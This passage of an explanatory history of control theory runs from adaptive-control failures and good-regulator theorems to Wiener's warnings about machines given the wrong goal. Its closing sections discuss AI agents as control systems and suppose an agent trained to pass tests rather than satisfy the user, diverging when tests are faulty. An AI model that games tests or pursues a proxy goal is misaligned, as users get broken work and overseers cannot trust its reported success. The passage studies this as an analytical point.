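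Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a plant that broke this assumption. The designer's equations described it as 2/(s + 1), and the real plant was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The extra factor makes no difference to a steady output, and its own motions die out within a fraction of a second. The controller set the plant's input to

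kᵣ × reference + kᵧ × output

and adjusted both gains to make the plant respond like the model 3/(s + 3). Each gain changed at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by the signal that the gain acted on.

The system settled when the reference was 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t, but when it was 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, the output and the gains grew until the system became unstable. A wave of 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, comes through the controlled plant half a cycle late, so feedback reinforces the error. The adjustment rule then makes this worse, because the product of two waves that have the same frequency and are in step is never negative, and a gain adjusted according to that product keeps growing.

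A small disturbance could cause the same instability more slowly. In one simulation with a constant reference of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, the output appeared to settle, but kᵧ drifted until the loop became unstable.

The drift was hard to notice because, with a constant reference, the plant reaches the right output whenever kᵣ = 0.5 − kᵧ. The gains kᵧ = −0.65 and kᵣ = 1.15 satisfy this, and so do −10 and 10.5, so someone watching a steady output could not tell the two settings apart. The designer's simplified plant is stable for every negative kᵧ, but the real one fails Maxwell's test once kᵧ falls below about −17 and begins to oscillate at 16.1 radians per second.

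Rohrs and colleagues found that the stability proofs for adaptive methods did not carry over to real plants, but they went further than their evidence in concluding that none of the methods they had studied could "be used with confidence". The outcome depends heavily on the input. A constant reference fixes only one relation between two gains, so both can drift. A slow wave fixes both gains if it is strong enough compared with the disturbance. Engineers can also stop the adjustment when the input is uninformative, or confine the gains to a safe range. All of these remedies require some knowledge of the part of the plant that the engineers left out of their model, such as the frequency at which it begins to matter.

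### The controller's own numbers

Doyle and others responded to such failures by including uncertainty about the plant in the design problem. In this approach, which they called robust control, the designer looks for a controller that works for every plant within a stated distance of the design equations. They still assumed that the controller itself would be implemented exactly.

In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) tested that supposition on controllers from four well-known optimal and robust methods, H₂, H∞, l₁ and μ, which differ in how they measure bad performance. In their examples, vanishingly small changes in the controller's coefficients made the whole loop unstable. Such changes are unavoidable because a controller is built from resistors with manufacturing tolerances or stored as rounded numbers in a computer.

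A digital filter that smooths a command shows on a small scale how a tiny change can matter. Without any input, it computes each output from the last four:

next y = 3.96y₁ − 5.8806y₂ + 3.881196y₃ − 0.96059601y₄,

where y₁ is the most recent. All four roots are 0.99, so any deviation eventually dies away. Change the last coefficient to 0.96059585, a difference in the seventh decimal place, and one root becomes 1.01. A deviation now grows by 1% at every step, which multiplies it by about 21,000 in 1,000 steps.

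The same filter can be built as four stages in a row, each of which keeps 0.99 of its previous value. An error a thousand times larger in one of these numbers changes 0.99 to 0.99016, which does no harm. The two versions behave identically with exact arithmetic, so the danger in this filter comes from the choice of parameters.

Critics also questioned the design problem chosen for the 1997 examples. In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Makila objected that the problem was well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that changing the optimisation criteria would easily fix it. Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, found that the stability measure in the original examples could be very conservative, making a controller look more fragile than it was. He, Rao and colleagues, in *Fragility and robustness of the control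 system*, blamed the criteria because H∞ design does not account for stability margins. Designers can also find controllers that are not fragile and perform only slightly worse than the optimal one.

Optimal control does not have to produce fragile controllers, as the critics rightly say. But their remedy is for the designer to explicitly require tolerance to implementation errors, so they accept that a controller can be optimal for its cost function and still be useless once built.

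### A limit on every linear design

Hendrik Bode, whose predictor had competed with Wiener's, published a law in 1945 that no choice of criteria can evade. Feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω by some factor S(ω). In the heated room, where nothing oscillated, the factor was 1/(1 + L). Bode's sensitivity integral concerns the logarithm of this factor over all frequencies. For a stable linear loop,

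∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable parts inside the loop),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The formula assumes that the loop gain falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies, as it does in practically every physical system. If nothing inside the loop is unstable by itself, the right-hand side is zero. Any reduction of disturbances at some frequencies then requires amplification at others.

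Suppose a designer wants to reduce disturbances tenfold at all frequencies from 0 to 1 radian per second. This contributes −ln 10, or about −2.3, to the integral. If the loop can act only up to 5 radians per second, the frequencies from 1 to 5 must offset this, so disturbances somewhere in that range grow by a factor of at least 1.8. If the plant also contains a quantity that grows as e^t when left alone, the integral must equal π instead of 0, and the minimum factor rises to 3.9.

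The law holds for any linear controller, whether it is built from steam valves or computers and however it is arranged internally. It is the kind of general truth about goal-seeking machines that the cyberneticians had hoped for. But the designer still depends on the hardware, because the speed of the sensors and motors determines how wide a band of frequencies the amplification can be spread over. If the band extends to 50 radians per second instead of 5, the amplification factor falls from 3.9 to about 1.12.

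### Verifying a learned controller

Engineers now also train neural networks to control robots and drones. Training adjusts the network's numbers until simulated runs go well, but a finite number of runs cannot cover every starting state. To prove that the network will reach its goal from states that were not simulated, engineers use a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. They look for a quantity, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and falling along every path.

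Take a plant with

rate of x = x + u,

whose motor can supply only values of u between −1 and 1. A small network has learned to output −2x, cut off at these limits. Let V = x², which changes at the rate 2x(x + u). This is negative whenever x lies between −1 and 1, except at zero itself, so the system returns to zero from anywhere in that range. Beyond it the motor is too weak and x runs away.

With thousands of units in the network, nobody can check the sign by hand, but a program can bound the output for a whole range of states at once. For every x between 0.6 and 0.7 the network's output is −1, so x + u lies between −0.4 and −0.3, and V is falling throughout the range. For x between 0.9 and 1.1, the bounds on x + u are −0.1 and 0.1, so it could be positive or negative, and the program divides the range and tries again. The number of ranges can grow exponentially with the number of state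 variables, the problem Bellman called the curse of dimensionality.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025), Haoyu Li, Xiangru Zhong and colleagues trained a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function. They extended a neural network verifier so that it could bound the function's rate of change. On their simulated systems, this verification ran between 40 and 10,000 times faster than an older general-purpose solver. The check covers every state in the verified region, which no set of test runs can do. It uses the network's parameters and could not be done from the controller's behaviour alone.

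Such a proof still applies only to the designer's equations for the plant. In the adaptive-control simulations, a Lyapunov proof establishes stability for the simplified plant, 2/(s + 1), with kᵧ = −20, but the real plant is unstable at that setting.

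## 1956–2026: Laws for every regulator

Bode's integral holds for every linear controller, but Ashby wanted laws that would also cover nonlinear systems such as brains, firms and many machines. In his 1956 book, he proposed asking of a machine "what are all the possible behaviours that it can produce?" rather than which one it will produce here and now. Counting these possibilities requires no equations of motion, and it led him to the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of possibilities that an observer can tell apart.

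### Nine disturbances and three responses

Ashby presented the law as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome, and the regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as low as possible.

Suppose a room starts at 20 degrees, cold weather can lower its temperature by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 8, and a heater has three settings, which add 0, 3 or 6 degrees.

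| Cooling by the weather | Heater off | Heater low | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| 1 | 19 | 22 | 25 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| 3 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| 5 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| 6 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| 7 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| 8 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

No temperature appears twice in the same column. With nine rows and only three columns, the regulator has to use at least one column for three or more rows, and those rows give different temperatures. So at least three temperatures remain possible, whatever the regulator does. This heater achieves that minimum by staying off for the first three rows, on low for the next three and on high for the last three, which keeps the room at 18, 19 or 20 degrees. It would need nine settings to hold the room at exactly 20.

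In general, if no outcome repeats within a column,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, with each quantity in bits:

log₂ (outcomes) ≥ log₂ (disturbances) − log₂ (responses).

For the heater this is 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585 bits, or log₂ 3. A similar limit holds on average when some disturbances are more common than others. The response and the outcome together identify the row, so they must carry at least as much information as the disturbance.

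The limit is the same for a heater, a gland or a government department. A regulator's internal organisation affects the limit only by determining how many responses it can match to the disturbance. If the heater's sensor distinguishes only "mild" from "cold", the heater can match at most two of its three settings to the weather, and at least five outcomes remain.

### Where the law becomes trivial

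The proof fails if outcomes repeat within a column. If one outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the limit drops to

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / (k × number of responses).

A deep cellar may stay at 12 degrees in any weather. Its table has a single column with 12 in all nine rows, so k = 9 and the limit is one outcome. Under the law, a regulator then needs to do nothing, because the earth around the cellar has already absorbed the disturbances.

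Repeats can also come from how someone describes the outcomes. If the household calls everything from 18 to 20 degrees "comfortable", that outcome appears three times in each column of the heater's table. Three settings are then enough to reach the limit, which is again one. Ashby's law is exact once someone has decided which differences count, and the heater itself does not determine that decision.

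The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not whether anyone wants them. If the three settings added 0, 1 and 2 degrees, the heater could still reduce the outcomes to three, but they would be 20, 17 and 14 degrees.

Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, interpret requisite variety as a rough match between the number of states in the regulator and in the system. They warn that a regulator with far too many states becomes ambiguous. This does not follow from Ashby's inequality, which sets no upper limit on the regulator's number of states. A heater with a hundred settings, for example, can leave 91 of them unused. The warning may still be good advice about learning machines, which can have trouble with surplus states.

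### "Every good regulator must be a model"

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant, an American systems theorist, published a theorem under the title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". An internal model is something inside a regulator that corresponds to the system it regulates, or that an observer can interpret as beliefs about that system. If the title were true, anyone who found a good regulator would know something about its internal structure without examining it.

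Conant and Ashby assumed that the system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator picks a response, possibly at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. State and response together determine the outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured predictability by the outcome's entropy, the average information in bits that an observer gains by learning the outcome. A constant outcome has an entropy of zero.

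The proof begins with the assumption that in some state the best regulator sometimes uses a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. For example, over all states, A might occur with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and a third outcome with 0.2. If the regulator instead used the first response more often in this one state, moving a probability of 0.1 from B to A, the probabilities would become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy would fall from 1.49 bits to 1.37. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not the best.

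In any given state, then, all the responses that a best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. Its response might still vary at random among these, as when a householder tosses a coin to decide which of two identical heaters to turn on. Conant and Ashby called such variation unnecessarily complex. Picking one response for each state removes it without changing the outcomes. The result is a function that assigns one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby called this function a model of the system because it maps the system's states onto the regulator's.

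The proof is sound, but its conclusion is much weaker than the title. It covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and the householder with the coin is just as good a regulator but not one of the simplest. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues credit the mathematician John Baez and the AI researcher John Wentworth with noticing this, in blog posts from 2016 and 2021 respectively.

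A function also doesn't have to resemble a model in any ordinary sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it may assign the same response to every state. In the deep cellar, a heater that is always off leaves the temperature at a perfectly predictable 12 degrees. This makes it a best regulator by Conant and Ashby's measure, although its "model" of the weather assigns "off" to every state.

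### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth objected that the regulator in the theorem already has access to the system's state, so it doesn't need to infer it. In his 2021 post, "Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem", the regulator receives only some evidence about the state and must store what it needs in memory before it learns which task it will face.

For example, a gardener reads a barometer in the evening, works out the chance of frost, and leaves a note for an assistant, who learns in the morning what it would cost to cover the plants. Covering them is worthwhile if the chance of frost is greater than the cost as a share of the plants' value. If the cost is always half their value, the gardener need only write "cover" or "don't cover", and a 10% and a 30% chance of frost can both lead to "don't cover". But if the cost might be a fifth of their value, the assistant should cover the plants at 30%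 and not at 10%, so the notes must differ. If the cost can be any share of their value, every difference in the chance of frost can matter, so the gardener has to write down the chance itself.

Wentworth's theorem generalises this. Suppose that for any two different probability distributions over the hidden state, some possible task requires different choices. An optimal regulator's memory must then distinguish all of these distributions, and if it keeps nothing else, its states match them one to one. Here "model" has its ordinary meaning of information about something unseen. The model is in the machine, because two readings that imply different probabilities must leave the machine in different states. The theorem does not determine how the memory encodes the probabilities. It also requires varied tasks, since a regulator with one fixed task may need only a single bit of memory.

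### The internal model principle

A thermostat has one task, and it detects disturbances only through its error, the difference between the set temperature and the actual one. While the error stays at zero, the thermostat gets no new information, but it must keep countering the cold. In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham worked out what such a controller must contain.

Let the room of the earlier chapters obey, with time in hours,

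rate of room temperature = outside − room + heat.

If the outside temperature is constant, integral action, as in Maxwell's governors, keeps the room at exactly 20 degrees. The controller sets the heat equal to a quantity z that holds its value when the error disappears:

rate of z = error.

The part that computes z is an integrator.

Now let the outside temperature swing by 5 degrees to either side of its average every 24 hours. To keep the room constant, the heat must also rise and fall every 24 hours, again without any error to prompt it. The integrator cannot produce this wave by itself. Two further quantities can:

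rate of p = error − ω² × q

rate of q = p,

where ω = 2π/24. When the error is zero, p and q go on swinging with a period of 24 hours, like a pendulum. If the heat is z + p, the swing of the room dies away completely.

| Controller | Daily swing of the room, to either side |
|---|---|
| Constant heat | 4.8 degrees |
| Integrator | 1.4 degrees |
| Integrator and 24-hour oscillator | 0 |
| Integrator and 23-hour oscillator | 0.13 degrees |

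Francis and Wonham proved that this is unavoidable under certain assumptions, which Ruffini (2025) lists in *The Algorithmic Regulator*: linear equations that do not change with time, a disturbance that a finite linear system could generate, and a single controller that must remove the error completely even if the plant changes slightly. The controller must then contain a copy of the system that generates the disturbance, one for each controlled output. Extensions to non-linear plants need more assumptions, and their guarantees usually hold only near the desired behaviour or within a limited region.

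The requirement that the controller tolerate changes in the plant is important. A controller with an outdoor thermometer would not have to generate the daily wave, but an open window would disrupt it, as it did the earlier thermostat of that kind. With the oscillator, the error still disappears after someone opens the window, provided the loop remains stable.

Unlike Conant and Ashby's function, the oscillator is a definite piece of internal organisation. An engineer can find it in the controller's equations, whether the controller is made of springs or software. It copies the pattern of the disturbance rather than the room, and the pattern need not have a single physical source. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that Wonham called the environment in his theory a "convenient fiction".

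Baltieri and colleagues also compare this kind of model with those in theories of the brain that treat perception as revising beliefs based on evidence. They show that an observer can describe the controller's internal copy as holding such beliefs, but only very limited ones, which change in step with the environment but are never altered by observations. This fits the oscillator, which keeps perfect time while the room's temperature no longer provides any new information.

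### Machines with no evident model

The slogan about good regulators is hardest to apply to simple machines that work well. The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described an imaginary cart in *Vehicles* (1984) with two light sensors in front and a motor for each rear wheel. Each sensor is wired to drive the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light and the right wheel turns faster, so the cart turns left towards the lamp. The cart has no memory, and only the light now falling on its sensors represents the lamp's position.

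Others used artificial evolution to produce agents that nobody had designed in detail. In 2003 the cognitive scientist Randall Beer analysed one, a simulated agent that moves from side to side below a falling object and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The program that evolved it kept and varied the small neural networks that did this best. Beer found no stored picture of a circle, but found that the agent scans the object by moving back and forth under it and that its decision emerges from this movement and the network's activity together.

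Rodney Brooks, whose robots also had no central model, drew a general principle from such successes. As Richens and colleagues recall, he argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of sensing and acting without explicit representations. A robot does not have to remember where everything is if it can look again.

These machines count against the general claim that people drew from the theorems, that control requires an internal picture of the thing controlled, but they do not refute the theorems themselves. Braitenberg's cart steers by a function of the light, which is all that Conant and Ashby's proof requires of the simplest regulator. Francis and Wonham's result does not apply to the cart, because the cart does not cancel a disturbance exactly.

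### Beliefs that an observer may attribute

Virgo and colleagues try to save the general claim by redefining "model". They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that move in steps. At each step the agent's state determines an action, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state.

A thermostat with two states, on and off, is a small example. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the thermostat is on and cools by 1 degree per step when it is off. The sensor reads "hot" at 21 degrees or more, "cold" at 19 or less, and "fine" at 20. "Hot" turns the thermostat off, "cold" turns it on, and "fine" leaves it as it was.

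| Thermostat | Room | Room after one step | Reading | New state of thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | Fine | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Hot | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Fine | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | Cold | On |
| On | 21 | 22 | Hot | Off |

The observer first chooses a good set, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. In this example, it contains every combination in which the room is from 19 to 21 degrees. A system in the good set can still leave it. In the last row, the room is at 21 degrees with the thermostat on, and one step later it is at 22.

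A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. The first four rows form such a set because each leads to another of the four. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

The observer can now use the regulating set to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. Whenever the thermostat is on, the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, so the observer attributes to it the belief that the room is at one of those temperatures. When it is off, the observer attributes to it the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees.

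These beliefs also change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees and heats it by 1 degree will expect 20 or 21. If the reading is then "hot", only 21 is possible, which is consistent with the belief "20 or 21" attributed to the thermostat when it is off. If the reading is "fine", only 20 is possible, but the thermostat stays on and its attributed belief returns to "19 or 20". The thermostat has lost some information, which the definition permits as long as the belief does not exclude a temperature that the evidence allows.

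Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The proof mostly translates one description into the other, since "the system never leaves this set" and "these beliefs never exclude the truth" express the same condition. They assume that the agent and its environment are deterministic and move in discrete steps, and they don't think it is obvious how to extend the result to chance events. They don't require linear equations, an optimal agent or a full view of the environment.

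Because the theorem is so general, the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. If the door stays open, the theorem assigns the doorstop an unchanging belief that the door and everything around it are somewhere in the regulating set. They contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change in detail with each clue. Braitenberg's cart has little more of a model than the doorstop, and Beer's agent probably lies between the doorstop and the detective. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, though they suggest that triviality depends on how far the states of agent and environment are intertwined.

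They acknowledge that an observer has to decide where the agent ends, what its goal is and which regulating set to consider, and that another observer may decide differently. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, on which they draw. Their definition of a good regulator treats agent and environment alike, apart from a technical choice about the order of events. One could therefore read the thermostat's table in the other direction and attribute to the room, when it is at 19 degrees, the belief that the thermostat is on. The regularities that make this possible are real features of the system. But if the room has beliefs in the same sense as the thermostat, having beliefs does not show which of them is in control.

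### What counts as a world model

AI researchers use the term "world model" for a system's knowledge of how its surroundings behave, but they disagree on what qualifies. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", because people apply the term to simulators and video generators, and even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing an implicit model. Recent works on regulators and agents also differ on what counts as a model.

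| Work | Main assumptions | What the model is | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgo and colleagues | Deterministic steps; the system can stay in the good set for ever | Beliefs that update consistently | In the observer's description, though real regularities support it |
| Alicea and colleagues | States of regulator and system correspond one to one | A compressed copy of the system, sometimes with a second model that supervises | In the regulator or its supervisor, by assumption |
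| Ruffini | Deterministic programs; shorter programs are more probable | Information that regulator and world share | In the relation between their shortest descriptions |
| Richens and colleagues | A finite, fully visible world; competence at many goals | Estimates of what each action leads to | In the agent's choices, from which an observer can calculate it |

Alicea and colleagues reinterpret Conant and Ashby without offering a new proof. The finished article appeared in May 2026 in an issue on world models in natural and artificial intelligence, according to *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026), an announcement by their research group, JOPRO. The article's one-to-one correspondence is stricter than Conant and Ashby's function, which may assign one response to many states. One of its examples is Daisyworld, James Lovelock's imaginary planet where dark daisies absorb sunlight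 and light daisies reflect it, keeping the temperature steady. Nothing on the planet aims at that temperature, which fits Alicea and colleagues' view that good regulation needs no purpose.

They also look for conditions under which regulation fails. In one proposal, signals from the system build up and reach the regulator in bursts, like avalanches on a heap of sand. Each burst drives the regulator away from its set point, and it can recover only if enough time passes before the next. Such cases show how much regulation can depend on a close match between regulator and system, but not that every successful regulator has one.

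### Regulation as compression

Ruffini compares what happens with the regulator on and with it off. A record of a well-heated room, "20, 20, 20" and so on, has a very short description, while a record of the same room without heating needs a long one, because it follows the weather. Let K stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a record or simulates a machine. The regulator is good if

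Δ = K(record with regulator off) − K(record with regulator on)

is greater than zero. The model is the information M that the regulator shares with the world, meaning the bits that one saves by describing the two together instead of separately. If every extra bit in a program halves its probability in advance, then after seeing the record, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

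C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. With a gap of 100 bits and 80 bits of shared information, this is C × 2⁻²⁰, or about C divided by a million.

Ruffini also concludes that regulators which share much less than Δ bits with their world are extremely unlikely as a group. This does not follow. Suppose the wind would swing a door in one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally complicated patterns, and a doorstop holds it still in all of them. The gap is close to 1,000 bits, but the doorstop takes only a few bits to describe, so it shares at most a few bits with any wind. Each pattern alone has a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as the formula requires, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so their combined probability is not small. A large gap is therefore compatible with a regulator that contains almost no information about the world.

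The measure is also difficult to apply. No program can calculate K for every record, so Ruffini suggests using ordinary file compressors, which give an upper limit on K. The difference between two upper limits is only an estimate of the gap and could have the wrong sign. He describes the regulator as acting "as if" its goal were to make the record simple, and does not claim that anything inside it calculates complexity.

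### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Wentworth's gardener had to keep the chance of frost because the task could vary. Richens and colleagues prove a related result about agents that accept many different goals, in a paper first circulated as "General agents need world models". They assume a finite world that the agent observes fully, where probabilities don't change and every state can be reached from every other. The agent can pursue goals of up to n ordered steps, and its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

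Their proof is a method for questioning the agent. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. An experimenter who does not know this number gives the robot a choice of two goals for its next ten pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot's first action must show which goal it has chosen. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65, so a perfect robot chooses "more" when r is 2 and "at most" when r is 3. The experimenter can calculate from this switch that the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.35.

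With longer goals the estimate improves. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.10 when n = 50 and 0.02 when n = 1,000. For rare events, however, the error may be larger than the probability itself, and an agent can do well without knowing much about them.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing goals only for the next step needs no such model. If pushing opens the door more often than kicking, the robot should push, whether the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. They tested their method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

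The result is consistent with Brooks's robots and Braitenberg's cart, because these have one goal or a few and cannot take on thousands of others. But it rules out a very flexible agent that never learns how its world works. The experimenter needs no access to the agent's insides, and learns what information its choices contain but not how it makes them. As with Moore's machines, many mechanisms could produce the same choices. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would pass the test as well as a planner. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, since they claim that the model exists in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and not that the agent uses it to plan.

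*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that far simpler questions are enough. The robot can choose between making the door open on the first push and having it stay shut for several pushes in a row. If each push has a 0.3 chance of opening the door, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.34 and the chance of four is 0.24. A perfect robot therefore bets on failure when the alternative to opening is three failures, and on opening when it is four. These two choices narrow the probability to between 0.28 and 0.32.

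Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is less than one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. He also drops the assumption that the agent sees the whole world. Even if all states look the same to it, an optimal agent must choose its first action as if it knew the hidden probabilities, a result Cifuentes finds counterintuitive.

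The reason is that his goals refer to the true states of the world, so the agent may achieve one without ever finding out. After the first choice it can move at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the states that matter. It only has to calculate correctly which bet is more likely to succeed. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that saw nothing would not need to know the world to be optimal. Cifuentes also suspects that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

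## 1960–2026: Machines given the wrong goal

A regulator can reach its goal exactly and still do harm if someone gave it the wrong goal. Wiener made this point in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that a machine may pursue the purpose put into it even though its owners wanted something else, and that it may act too fast for them to correct it.

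### The bottle factory

Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The machinery follows its program, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

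His gravest example was war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day control the launch of weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, a machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the country.

Any of these machines can do harm without being cleverer than its owner if it finishes before the owner understands what it is doing, just as a car can hit a wall before the driver can react. Wiener added that an owner with the power to stop a machine also needs information to use that power, because "human action is a feedback action." He compared an owner without this information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they send no signals about his position.

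Wiener therefore advised people to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" if they could not interfere with the machine once it had started. This condition is important because an owner who sees the bottles piling up and can stop the line the next morning does not need a perfect instruction.

### Samuel's reply

Wiener's best evidence that machines could outperform their designers was a checkers program at IBM. It scored each move by adding weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and it adjusted the weights by comparing games won with games lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

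Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions, he said, are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, the press had presented Wiener as a better-educated successor to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines might take control of mankind.

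Samuel was right that machines do not work by magic, but Wiener's examples do not assume that they do. The owner of the bottle factory specified maximum production, and the unsaleable bottles followed from that instruction. Samuel explained where a machine's purposes come from, whereas Wiener had asked whether the people who supply them can foresee the results in time. Samuel wrote the rule by which his program adjusted its weights, yet he could not foresee its moves well enough to beat it.

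Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's later fears as "largely unjustified" and as an "almost paranoid obsession". He was commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had seen no independent will in machines, only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and on that point the two men agreed. By 1981, three decades of mostly useful computers also supported Samuel's view, though nearly all of them followed instructions that people had written line by line.

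### An AI agent as a control system

A present-day AI agent consists of a language model and a program called a harness, which carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to correct wrong totals in its checkout software. The terms of control theory fit the agent fairly well.

| Control term | Heated room | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value | 20 degrees | Correct totals, as the request and the tests describe them |
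| Plant | The room and its heater | The shop's software |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Test results and error messages |
| Error | Degrees below 20 | Failing tests, as the model interprets them |
| Action | More or less heat | Edits to the code |
| Disturbance | A cold night | A colleague's edit, or a change in a payment service |

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) similarly treats the model's rule for choosing actions as the regulator and the results from its tools as the feedback. This feedback is text rather than a number like a thermometer reading. A model can therefore receive an error message and produce the same plan again, a failure the paper calls "feedback blindness".

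*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) places the controller in the harness. It calls the model by itself open-loop, because the model retains nothing between steps except what the harness supplies, and it attributes recovery from errors to the harness and not the model. But recovery depends on both, since the harness determines whether an error message reaches the model, and the model must then use that message.

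Training is an earlier loop that produces the agent. Developers have the model attempt many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and a procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training therefore changes the controller, while the loop in use ordinarily changes the shop's software and leaves the model's numbers alone. Ashby's homeostat also had a fast loop and a slow one, but its slow loop never stopped, so it could rewire itself after someone reversed a connection. A released model can use a correction in the text it is given, but its numbers stay the same until developers train it again.

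Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define five levels of agency, from a fixed control law to an agent that designs its own control system and objectives while it runs. An agent at the highest level could remove an error by changing its goal, like a thermostat that turned its own dial down to match a cold room.

### Goals without a dial

The map is least reliable in its first row. Anyone can turn a thermostat's dial from 20 to 18 degrees without altering the rest of the device, but a trained network need not store its goal as a separate value. Take a cart at position x metres that moves at a speed of

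6 − 2x

metres per second. It always settles at x = 3, although the number 3 appears nowhere in the rule. Change the 2 to 4, and the cart corrects its position more strongly but also settles somewhere else, at 1.5. The two numbers together determine both the goal and the strength of the correction. A language model has billions of numbers, and training adjusts them together.

Designers can write a goal into an agent's instructions. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes research in which each agent receives an explicit controlled variable and set point. People can check the written set point, but the network's training determines how the agent responds to it.

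The training reward is not a reference value either. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with 20 degrees while it works, and stops heating when the room gets there. A reward usually has no such target, since a higher score counts as better. The reward changes the agent's parameters during training, and the agent may receive no reward once it is in use.

Suppose that in every training task, a program passed the tests exactly when it did what the user had asked. A network that aimed to pass the tests would earn the same rewards as one that aimed to satisfy the user, so the rewards could not favour either. The two would behave differently only on tasks with faulty tests.

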